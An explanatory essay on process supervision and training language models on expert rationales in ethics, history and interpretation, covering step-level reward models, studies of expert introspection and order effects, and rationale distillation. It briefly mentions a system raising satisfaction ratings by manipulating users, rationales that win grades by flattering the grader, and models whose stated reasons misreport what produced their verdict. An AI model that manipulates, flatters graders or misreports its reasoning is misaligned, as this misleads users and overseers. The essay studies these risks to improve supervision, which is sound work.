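# Supervising reasoning steps in domains where no final answer can be checked

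## What supervising reasoning means when no answer can be checked

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers who want one to reason well usually have it write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer, and then train it on the output. Outcome supervision rewards the model only for its final answer, while process supervision rewards or corrects the individual steps.

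Both methods were developed in mathematics, where final answers can be checked against a key. Ethics, history and the interpretation of texts often have no such key, so developers work with rationales instead. A rationale is a written chain of reasons for a verdict, such as a moral judgment, a historical explanation or a reading of a poem. Developers can fine-tune a model on specialists' rationales, training it further to imitate them. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own arguments and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Such training might teach a model to reason, bring out an ability it already had, or only teach it to sound like a scholar. These effects are hard to tell apart, for reasons that are easiest to see in mathematics.

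### A right answer with a wrong step

Suppose Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 in two days. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave this problem to a model trained on final answers. It also got 12, but its second step multiplied 6 by 2 because "there are 2 days in a day". Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks because the final answer is correct, while process supervision accepts the first step and marks the second one wrong.

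Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used grade-school math problems to compared training on final answers alone with training on people's written solutions. The two models had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% for the answer-trained model and 22.3% for the model that learned to imitate written solutions. Human checkers then read solutions that reached the right answer, and found at least one bad step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained model. The checkers often disagreed with each other, so both figures have wide margins of error, but the gap persisted (12.4% against 4.4%) when a separate scoring model picked the best of many attempts.

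Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) took process supervision much further at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder problems, and used the labels to train a reward model, a model that scores another model's work. For each test problem, the reward model picked one solution from a large pool. Its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time, much more often than that of a reward model trained on outcomes.

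### Step labels lean on the answer

The people or programs judging steps could still rely on known answers. Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers the correct final answers because an answer can help a labeler who has misunderstood the problem. They also used the answers to choose which solutions to label, looking for convincing ones that ended in a wrong number. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a complete reference solution, and their instructions defined a major mistake partly as a step that one would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

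Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without human labelers, and their method makes the dependence explicit. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate that potential by trial. A second model, the completer, takes the solution up to step $i$ and finishes it $N$ times, which gives answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. If $a^*$ is the known answer, the soft score of the step is

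$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*),$$

the share of continuations that reach it. The hard score is 1 if any continuation reaches $a^*$ and 0 if none does. Suppose the completer starts from "6 masks a day", finishes the problem eight times, and gets 12 in six of them. The soft score is 0.75 and the hard score is 1.

This works fairly well as a cheap substitute for human labels. On 160 steps that the researchers labeled by hand, the hard score was 86% accurate with four continuations. It got worse with more continuations, probably because a bad step then has more chances to reach the right number. But the step with two days in a day gets a perfect score, because it already ends in 12 and so every continuation does too.

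*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers trained on different kinds of step label. The scorers were first tested on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in a mathematical solution. Labels from continuations gave a score of 40.1 out of 100, labels from a language model that read each step gave 46.5, and human labels gave 56.5 with less than a third as much data. The same scorers then chose among eight solutions, and each choice was graded by its final answer. On this test, the scorer trained on continuation labels did slightly better than the one trained on human labels, with 65.9% against 64.9%. A developer who looked only at final answers would not have seen that the continuation-trained scorer was much worse at finding mistakes.

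Later work has kept the estimate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still starts from it, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it "remains anchored to the final target". *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formalizes this dependence on the answer with a definition under which any incorrect step means the answer must be wrong. By that definition, the mask solution contains no incorrect step.

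### What goes missing without the answer

Without $a^*$, the formula has nothing to compare the continuations with. A developer could use the most common verdict instead, but then a step would score well for leading where models usually go anyway. Labelers also lose the means of catching their own misreadings, researchers can no longer pick out solutions that are convincing but certainly wrong, and nobody can grade the scorer by checking whether the solutions it prefers turn out right. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train step scorers without step labels or known answers, but they established that the scorers work by testing them on ProcessBench, which has labels.

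Reasoning can still be supervised when there is no final answer to check. A mathematical proof has no number at the end to compare with an answer key, but each step still either follows or doesn't. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) moved from final-answer rewards to a trained verifier that looks for flaws in proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) got their step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A model wrote each proof step in both English and Lean, and Lean's result became the label for the English step. This produced 152,000 labeled steps without human annotators. A small verifier trained on them labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2% before training.

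Even in mathematics, the labels are noisy. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model read a sample of steps blind. In each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps labelled as errors to be sound. In most of these cases, the mathematics was fine but the Lean version had failed. A mathematician can still settle a doubtful label by going back to the proof.

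Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. By that rule, process supervision suits ethics and history. They also explain why their own results may not carry over to other domains. In mathematics a bad step usually makes the answer wrong, so even a scorer trained only on answers learned to track the steps. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels only 77%. Where the outcome is somebody's approval, a bad step can improve it, as when a system gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. In ethics or history, a rationale could similarly get a higher grade by flattering its grader.

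### Which questions have no answer key

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, a collection of criticisms with expert ratings, give a usable definition of the hard cases. A conceptual question, in their sense, has two properties:

- Nobody has realistic access to a true answer, and there is no widely accepted method for settling the matter.
- People can nevertheless make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

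People have no agreed way to check answers to most questions in ethics, or to questions about free will and consciousness. They do agree on how to find out whether a chemical causes cancer, so that question is checkable even if the answer takes a long time to find. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, a proof can settle whether a given set of axioms is consistent, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

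History and interpretation also mix checkable questions with conceptual ones. Anyone can check that Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. Historians share a good deal of method but have no procedure that would settle how much blame for the wider war belongs to the alliance system. What two ministers said in an unrecorded conversation can't be checked either, but debate won't recover it, so the question fails the second half of the definition. A reader of *The Turn of the Screw* can check whether a quotation is accurate and which edition it comes from, but whether the ghosts are real or the governess imagines them is a conceptual question. Yang and colleagues call tasks that allow partial checking "semi-verifiable", and a good deal of scholarship fits that description.

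Logical validity is one of the parts of reasoning that can be checked, but checking it helps a developer less than one might hope. Cooper and colleagues give an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and a logic checker would pass it. But it doesn't start from plain facts alone, because some of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are about what people ought to do, and saying that they are all true is already a moral claim.

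### A promise and a broken inference

An invented case shows what a supervisor of moral reasoning would have to catch. Tom drives a school bus and has begun to have blackouts. Maya promised him that she would tell no one. She has since asked him to stop driving, he has refused, and nobody else knows. May she tell his employer? Here is a rationale in four steps:

1. Maya gave Tom her word, and that is a reason to stay silent even now that silence is uncomfortable.
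2. If Tom blacks out at the wheel, children who never agreed to the risk may die.
3. Tom has refused to stop driving and nobody else knows, so Maya cannot both keep her promise and protect the children.
4. When she cannot do both, preventing deaths outweighs keeping a secret, so she may tell the employer.

Step 3 could be replaced, with everything else unchanged, by "Telling the employer would make certain that Tom does not drive, so Maya cannot both keep her promise and protect the children." The new step reads just as well, but its conclusion does not follow, because the fact that telling the employer would work does not show that nothing else would.

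Both versions end in the same verdict, so outcome supervision cannot tell them apart, as with the masks. Continuation scoring would also fail, because if a developer entered "she may tell" as the known answer, either version of step 3 would lead there and score well. But a human reader can see what is wrong with the altered step 3, even if they reject the verdict. Someone who thinks that promises of secrecy bind whatever the consequences will reject step 4, and there is no answer key to prove them wrong, but they can still find the flaw in step 3.

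The flaw also affects the verdict when the facts change. Suppose Tom has agreed to stop driving and has handed over his keys. The original step 3 no longer holds, so it can't support the verdict. But the altered step 3 is as plausible as before, and it still leads to the conclusion that telling is permissible. Two versions of a question that differ in one such fact form a minimal pair.

### What training might have done

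If a model writes better essays after training on a few thousand expert rationales for cases like Maya's, three things may have happened, and each would lead to different behavior.

If training taught the model to reason, it now finds the faulty step and changes its verdict when Tom hands over the keys. It also does this in cases unlike those it trained on, such as a question about a doctor's duty of confidentiality or the disputed cause of a historical event. The original model could not do this, even with careful instructions, worked examples and many attempts.

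If training drew out an existing ability, the original model can pass the same tests as the trained one when prompted well, and a small amount of training should improve it a lot. Cooper and colleagues expect something like this. They suppose that stronger models have more philosophical ability, but that it may take effort to elicit because the models learned from both good and bad arguments. They found that a few worked examples in the prompt could get models to think harder and avoid some of their mistakes. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) partly supports this view. It found that language models generally did better than non-expert people on standard ethical vignettes, but it warns that these vignettes present the morally relevant facts already picked out, and so may substantially overestimate the models' ability. Maya's case has the same fault, since nearly every detail in it is morally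 relevant.

If the model learned only form, its vocabulary, sentence structure and hedging improve, and readers may rate it higher. But it is no better at finding the faulty step, and its verdict either stays the same when a relevant fact changes, such as who has the keys, or changes when someone only rewords the question. Fine-tuning can change form. Lightman and colleagues used it only to make their model put each step on a new line, and said they did not intend it to teach any new skill.

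Philosophers and computer scientists have several names for the form-only result. *Moral competence* is the capacity to give acceptable answers for morally relevant reasons, while *moral performance* is just giving acceptable answers. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a plan for testing the difference, told UAB Reporter (2026) that a model can perform well without understanding. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' term "facsimile problem" for cases where a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), a facsimile should fail when somebody challenges specific inferences in its argument. In Maya's case, that would mean asking why telling is the only way.

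Some evidence supports this worry. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all of them used the language of the highest stages of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt. In some models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and attributes it to alignment training, but acknowledges that it infers the cause from correlations. The mismatch between justification and action is stronger evidence than the uniformly lofty language, which is weak evidence by itself because a competent reasoner might talk that way too.

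Training is likely to have a mixture of these effects. A model might pick up the register everywhere, get better at familiar dilemmas because training drew out an existing ability, and acquire one new habit, such as looking for a gentler alternative, that works only for promises. The line between teaching an ability and drawing it out is also blurry, because it depends on how hard someone tried to elicit the ability from the original model. One successful prompt proves the ability was there, but even after a hundred failures, another prompt might succeed.

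### If simulated reasoning is reasoning

Some philosophers would reject the contrast between reasoning and its imitation. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that this can be purely behavioral. A model that imitates a person thinking aloud can build on its own text, detect an error and reach a result that it could not have reached in one step. They count this as reasoning whether or not it involves any understanding. They add that people are similar, since children learn to reason by copying others and adults rely most days on rules of thumb whose principles they never understood.

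This is a good argument against inferring that a model does not reason because it learned by imitation. The three results remain distinct, because all of them are already claims about behavior. Kempt and Lavie also concede that simulated reasoning is brittle, that it lacks common sense and grounding in the world, and that one wrong step can carry through to the conclusion. They discuss the view that a reasoner without a causal picture of the world will confuse cases that are only superficially alike. The two versions of Tom's story, with and without the keys, are such cases.

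Even when no final answer can be checked, researchers can still test whether a model catches a bad reasoning step, whether its verdict depends on the relevant facts and not on irrelevant ones, and whether these abilities carry over to new kinds of questions. They need separate tests for faithfulness, which is whether the written reasons produced the verdict, because a model can behave well and still misreport why.

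The definition is harder to apply outside mathematics. "Solving a problem" has a clear behavioral meaning when there is a solution to compare with, but in Maya's case somebody first has to say what would count as a solution. Kempt and Lavie's account of how reasoning models came about raises the same difficulty. They write that imitating human solutions teaches a model the format of reasoning, and that the jump in ability comes afterward, from reinforcement learning against human rankings or automatic checks. Maya's verdict can't be checked automatically, so only human rankings are left, and people may rank the broken rationale as high as the sound one.

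## Collecting expert rationales and knowing what they record

A developer who wants a model to learn from specialists must first decide what to ask them for. An ethicist given Maya's case, for example, could write an essay defending a verdict, think aloud while working through the case, criticize someone else's argument about it, or just answer "she may tell."

| Material | What it captures | What it misses | What it costs |
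|---|---|---|---|
| Finished essay | A complete argument, with evidence and replies to objections | False starts, abandoned verdicts, routine checks | Little if the essay already exists, a lot if an expert writes it to order |
| Think-aloud protocol (a transcript of someone voicing their thoughts as they work) | What the expert notices, doubts and reconsiders | Influences the expert is unaware of, and often a connected argument | Expert time, plus transcription and annotation |
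| Critique of another person's argument | A particular fault, and why it is a fault | How to build a case from nothing | Little writing, but a steady supply of arguments worth criticizing |
| Bare judgment | Verdicts on a large number of cases | All of the reasons | Very little per case, but many cases |

Essays are the obvious first source of expert rationales because so many already exist, and some developers extract rationales from published scientific papers. *BC Protocol* (2026), which sets out a method for collecting experts' reasoning as training data, rejects written text altogether. It argues that people who write for readers delete the leaps, reversals and trial and error that a model would need to see. It proposes a live spoken conversation between two people instead, because follow-up questions leave the expert no time to prepare a tidy monologue. The argument is plausible but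 theoretical, and an expert who is asked "why did you rule that out?" may invent a reason on the spot.

A critique can be very short. In Maya's case, one sentence is enough to expose the altered step 3, whatever the critic thinks of the verdict. Cooper and colleagues collected critiques and had experts rate them.

Think-aloud protocols take the most work per page. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, largely blame the labor of transcription and annotation for the method's decline in psychology. They automated both jobs and analyzed 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Each move in that game is a small piece of arithmetic, so software can follow it more easily than a historian's spoken reasoning. Having a language model generate the transcripts in place of experts would save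 even more work, but it may well lose the experts' hesitations. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared model-written transcripts with those of real students and found the models too coherent, too wordy and too confident.

### Historians reading about Lexington

For *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, Wineburg (1991) taught eight historians and eight high school students to think aloud, then recorded them as they read the same eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolutionary War. The documents included eyewitness accounts, a textbook passage and an extract from a novel. Wineburg also asked the participants to rank the documents by trustworthiness.

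The students were strong and had all taken four years of history. On a short quiz about the period, two of them outscored one of the historians. But the historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel, while one of the best students ranked it first because it was "just reporting the facts". According to the textbook, the colonists "stood their ground", which contradicts the accounts from both sides.

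In a companion paper on the same study, *Historical Problem Solving*, Wineburg (1991) named three habits that separated the groups:

- **Sourcing** is looking at who wrote a document before reading it. Historians did this 98% of the time and students 31%.
- **Corroboration** is comparing documents with one another before accepting what any of them claims. The students rarely did it, and contradictions flustered them.
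- **Contextualization** is placing a document in its time and circumstances. One letter, addressed to Britain, described Massachusetts as "refusing with her sister colonies" to submit. A historian took this as an appeal to the other colonies, because he remembered how hard it had been at the time to get them to hold together.

These habits did not depend much on knowing the period. A medievalist who could answer only a third of the quiz questions still read the letter much as his better-informed colleagues did, asking what its author wanted it to achieve. A developer would like a model to learn that way of reading, but finished essays are a poor source of examples because few historians would bother to write that they looked at the author's name first.

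The sample was tiny and the task was narrow. Baron (2012), in *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites*, objects that studies like this one reduce historians' expertise to work with texts and pictures, when buildings, tools and clothing are evidence too. The transcripts also contain mistakes. Ezra Stiles, a minister and later president of Yale, called the colonists at Lexington "peasants" in his diary, and two historians took this as class contempt. Wineburg points out that the word could be an insult at the time or just mean someone who worked the land. One of the two, whom Wineburg interviewed while piloting the study, also put Stiles in the wrong church. A model trained on that transcript would learn this false fact along with a good habit.

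Thinking aloud requires less of people than explaining themselves does, because they report only their thoughts as they have them, not the mental process that produced those thoughts. In an essay or interview, experts are usually asked why they reached a verdict, and there are good reasons to doubt their answers.

### Reasons composed after the judgment

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

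They also retell an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord moving. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, gave a vivid and specific rationale that left out the hint, explaining that the solution had arrived along with an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

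Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by working out what would plausibly have caused them. These explanations are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their studies how often people misreport their reasons in general.

More recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect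 match, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice, which suggests that they weren't just inferring their reasons from their behavior. But participants didn't have to discover an influence as odd as the position of a pair of stockings, because the researchers gave them the list of attributes. An ethicist looking at Maya's case has no such list.

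When people make moral judgments, they may be especially likely to find their reasons after they have already decided. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) discusses a story in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately call this wrong and then look for reasons. They suggest inbreeding and emotional damage, remember that the story rules out both, and in many cases end up saying they just know it is wrong. Haidt proposes that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people reason afterward, like a lawyer building a case. He offers this as a plausible alternative to older theories, not as an established fact, and he names philosophers as a possible exception because they are one of the few groups that researchers have found to reason well.

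### Philosophers and the order of cases

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested philosophers with pairs of well-known moral cases. In Switch, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save them only by pushing a man into its path. People are more likely to judge the two cases alike if they see Push first. The order has no moral relevance, but it affected professional philosophers as much as it affected other people.

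The order of the cases also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. This doctrine would justify switching but not pushing. In a blog post about the study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first, compared with 46% after seeing Push first. When the researchers arranged a second pair of cases to influence answers in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among people with PhDs who specialized or claimed competence in ethics, it was 62% against 29%. Schwitzgebel's interpretation was that the philosophers were using their skill to choose principles that rationalized a judgment they had already made.

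The follow-up supports only part of this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. The order of the cases again affected judgments. Among philosophy professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the paired cases as equally bad or good when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Neither familiarity with the cases nor a forced pause for reflection reduced the effect. Wording had an even larger effect than order. Given a choice between a safe program and a gamble, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but only 32% did when the same numbers were described by how many would be saved.

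The shift in endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not replicate, however. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first. Their answers about a different principle, on harming people face to face, did depend on which version of the case they had seen. The evidence is therefore strong that irrelevant details change experts' verdicts on cases like these, and mixed on whether experts then adjust their principles to fit. The first finding is already a problem for anyone collecting rationales, because two ethicists could give opposite verdicts on Maya depending on which case they had read before hers, and both could write a fluent defense without mentioning that earlier case.

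### Why a late reason can still be a good one

Suppose an ethicist decided that Maya may tell the employer as soon as the story mentioned children, and thought of the four steps later. The original step 3 is still sound, because Tom has refused to stop driving and nobody else knows, and these facts support the step however the ethicist came to think of them. Similarly, mathematicians often guess a result before they can prove it, and this doesn't count against the proof. A developer who wants to supervise steps needs to know whether each one supports the next, which is a separate question from how the expert reached the conclusion.

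Schwitzgebel accepts this, writing in the comments under his post that someone rationalizing after the fact might hit on the truth and even defend it soundly. Another commenter, Jeremy Pierce, goes further and suggests that finding principles to fit our judgments about cases may be the right way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel answers that the problem is what influences the judgments. If an expert's principles follow from verdicts that depend on the order of the questions, the expert isn't applying those principles consistently.

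I think the reply succeeds for single rationales but is weaker for a whole collection of them.

An expert who starts from a verdict looks for reasons in its favor, so the rationale can omit the consideration that would have overturned the verdict, even if every line is sound. A model trained on thousands of these rationales would get many examples of defending a verdict and hardly any of abandoning one. Critiques suffer less from this, because anyone can check whether an inference fails without knowing how the critic noticed it. Haidt also thinks that people seldom overturn their own intuitions by private reasoning, but that someone else's argument can prompt a new intuition.

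### Labels for judgment that experts struggle to explain

Sometimes experts can give a verdict easily but can't say much about how they reached it. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from the investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines, which wanted a model to sort through the documents that reach investors every day. The six tasks included deciding whether a news article mattered to a senior investment professional and finding where the boilerplate in an email began. Investors find these tasks trivial but "get stuck when articulating their decision process". For instance, an article about Donald Trump insisting that Greenland is his did not count as relevant, but one about stocks falling after he threatened China with tariffs did.

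The researchers first tried describing the experts' judgment in the prompt. Five leading models from the first half of 2026 averaged about 48% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task, and about 77% when it included instructions written by the experts. Part of the improvement came from the experts' explanation that a small company's stock market launch is relevant to finance but uninteresting to an investor who follows whole economies. Automatic prompt-writing methods did not raise accuracy further, and the investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in daily work. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on documents that experts had labeled, and report that it beat every leading model they tested at a fraction of the cost.

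Both partners have an interest in this result, since Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service on which the team trained the model, and Bridgewater uses models like it. Written instructions alone raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points, which complicates the claim that the judgment resists explanation. Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not whether a document later proved useful. That is fine for a firm that wants to reproduce its own taste. In Maya's case, a model trained this way would learn what a particular group of ethicists tends to answer, without giving anyone reasons to inspect.

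A developer could ask a language model to supply the missing reasons. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tries something similar with mathematics teaching. The researchers gave a model tutoring conversations with replies from novice tutors and expert teachers, and asked it to infer the decisions the experts had to make before replying. Comparing the two groups is a sensible way to find what the experts do differently, but the result is a hypothesis about their thinking. A developer should label it as one and keep it separate from experts' own rationales.

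### What to ask experts to write down

Most of these weaknesses are easier to deal with during collection than afterward. A finished rationale for Maya's case might never mention that she could offer to drive Tom to a doctor or ask his sister to talk to him. If the ethicist considered these options and rejected them, the record should include them and the reasons for rejecting them. Step 3 depends on there being no gentler way to protect the children, so a record without the rejected options gives a model no example of the search for one. Experts should note rejected options as they work, since a list made later may be another plausible reconstruction.

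Rationales from experts who disagree with the majority are also worth keeping. If seven ethicists say that Maya may tell and three say that she may not, the three dissenters may still accept the first three steps and reject only the claim that preventing deaths outweighs keeping a secret. Storing their rationales along with the majority verdict shows where the dispute lies and stops a model from treating a contested step as settled. Some disagreement will come from the order of the cases, so the developer should vary the order between experts and record the order each expert saw. Giving some experts the same case again months later would show how much of the disagreement comes from experts being inconsistent.

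Finally, the expert can mark the step the verdict most depends on and name a fact that, if different, would change the verdict. In Maya's case, that might be step 3 and Tom's refusal to stop driving. This takes a minute and gives the developer a minimal pair, the original case and a second version in which Tom hands over his keys. The mark is still a self-report, and the expert may be as wrong about it as the shoppers were about the stockings. So the developer should give the second version to other ethicists who reached the same verdict and marked the same step, without telling them what answer to expect. If they still say that Maya may tell the employer, the verdict depended on something other than step 3.

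## Training a model to copy written reasoning

The simplest way to use expert rationales is to fine-tune a model to imitate them. The model receives Maya's case and then the ethicist's rationale, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the one the ethicist wrote more likely. The procedure is the same whether the rationales come from fifty ethicists or one famous philosopher.

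### What the imitation loss measures

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a question $q$ and a rationale with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it is the average negative log-probability of each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss on each token is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero if the model was certain of the token, 1 nat if the model gave it a probability of 37%, and 4 nats if the probability was 2%. Every token has the same weight, so "moreover" counts as much as "refused".

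Suppose a rationale has 400 tokens. In this invented example, 388 of them carry form, such as connecting words, hedges and the stock phrases of moral philosophy. The other 12 carry the inference, such as the words in step 3 about Tom refusing to stop and nobody else knowing. Fine-tuning improves both groups:

| Tokens | Number | Average loss before | Average loss after | Contribution to the fall in mean loss |
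|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 388 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 388 × 0.5 / 400 = 0.485 |
| Inference | 12 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 12 × 3.0 / 400 = 0.09 |
| All | 400 | 2.06 | 1.485 | 0.575 |

Form accounts for 84% of the improvement in mean loss. The loss would have fallen from 2.06 to 1.575 even if the model had learned nothing about the inference, and a developer watching the curve would have seen no sign of a problem. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reason.

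In this example, the model still learned a lot about the inference, since the probability of a typical inference token rose from about 2% to 37%. The inference's share of the total is small only because it has so few tokens, so the small share isn't evidence that the model learns only form. Training doesn't give individual inference tokens weaker corrections either, because the correction to the model's score for the right token is proportional to one minus that token's probability. A token at 2% therefore gets a slightly larger correction than one at 14%.

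Real text also doesn't divide so neatly. To predict "cannot both keep her promise and protect the children", a model might have to keep track of what Tom has done, or it might only have learned that ethicists often write this sort of thing at this point. The altered step 3, which argued only that telling the employer would work, ends in the same words. If a model assigns those words the same probability after either beginning, it has learned the phrase rather than the inference. Even the loss on the 12 inference tokens would not reveal this unless someone also measured it on the altered version.

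During training, the model always continues from the expert's own words, so the loss also doesn't measure how well the model recovers from its own bad steps.

### Distilling a larger model's reasons

Rationale distillation means fine-tuning a model on rationales written by a stronger model or by people. In 2023 its main attraction was that it made small, cheap models more accurate. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, gave Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, about ten worked examples per task and had it write a rationale and an answer for each new question. They then trained much smaller models, called T5, on two jobs at once. If the input began with one marker, T5 had to give the answer, and if it began with another, T5 had to give the rationale. The loss had a part for each job:

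$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

The label is the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rationale. Because the answer has its own term, a long rationale doesn't reduce the answer's weight.

On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a T5 model with 220 million parameters did better when trained with rationales on an eighth of the examples than when trained on all of them with answers alone. On a harder version of the task, a model with 770 million parameters trained with rationales outperformed PaLM.

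Training on the rationale and answer as a single text worked less well than using the two-part loss. On the harder version, accuracy was 43.6% with answers alone, 43.5% with the joined text, and 49.6% with the two-part loss. On commonsense questions, the joined text did slightly worse than answers alone.

The small model doesn't have to write any reasons before it answers, which Hsieh and colleagues count as an advantage because it saves computation. But the written reasons can't have produced the answer, since the model generates the two separately. Learning to write rationales evidently changed the model in a way that improved its answers. A model trained this way on Maya's case would produce a verdict and an essay, and the method wouldn't guarantee that they agreed.

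### When rationales make answers worse

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that adding rationales at least does no harm. They used 18 datasets, including math problems, science questions, news classification and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer. They trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write a rationale and then an answer, and another copy to write only the answer.

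Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four math datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, the drop in accuracy disappeared. So the content of the rationales caused the drop, rather than the extra length or the format.

The researchers also read 100 questions that the rationale-trained model got wrong and the answer-trained model got right. In 57 of them, the rationale was illogical. One question asked whether Jeffrey or Hunter "wakes up late", in a sentence explaining why Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch TV. The model wrote that Jeffrey stays up later because the other person wakes up late, and chose Hunter. The researchers comment that in such cases models "only mimic the form of reasoning steps". Another 18 rationales were sensible but missed the point, and 23 mostly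 repeated the question.

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, found a similar pattern in Chinese-language tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting the stance of a text. They attribute it partly to averaging the loss over all tokens, which lets long rationales outweigh short answers, so the model doesn't learn the answers properly. In the 400-token example, the inference was outweighed in the same way.

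Their solution resembles that of Hsieh and colleagues: average the loss over the answer tokens and the rationale tokens separately, then add the two. Here are the average scores on five tasks for three sizes of model:

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then answer | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Separate losses, answering directly | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

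The harm from writing the rationale first shrinks from 12 points to about 4 as models grow. Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these, so the harm may be gone. The benefit from separate losses also shrinks, to less than half a point.

Rationales helped somewhat with new kinds of task. When Shi and colleagues tested models on a task left out of training, the models trained with separate losses beat those trained on answers in every comparison. The smallest model improved from 26.9 to 41.1 on Chinese linguistics, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained at most 2.4 points on any task. These results are better evidence of a transferable skill than a high score on familiar tasks, although they come from a single training run per model.

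Separate losses keep the rationale from outweighing the answer, but the 12 inference tokens are still outweighed by the other tokens in the rationale. A developer could give the inference tokens their own loss term if experts had marked the step their verdict most depends on, but neither team tried this.

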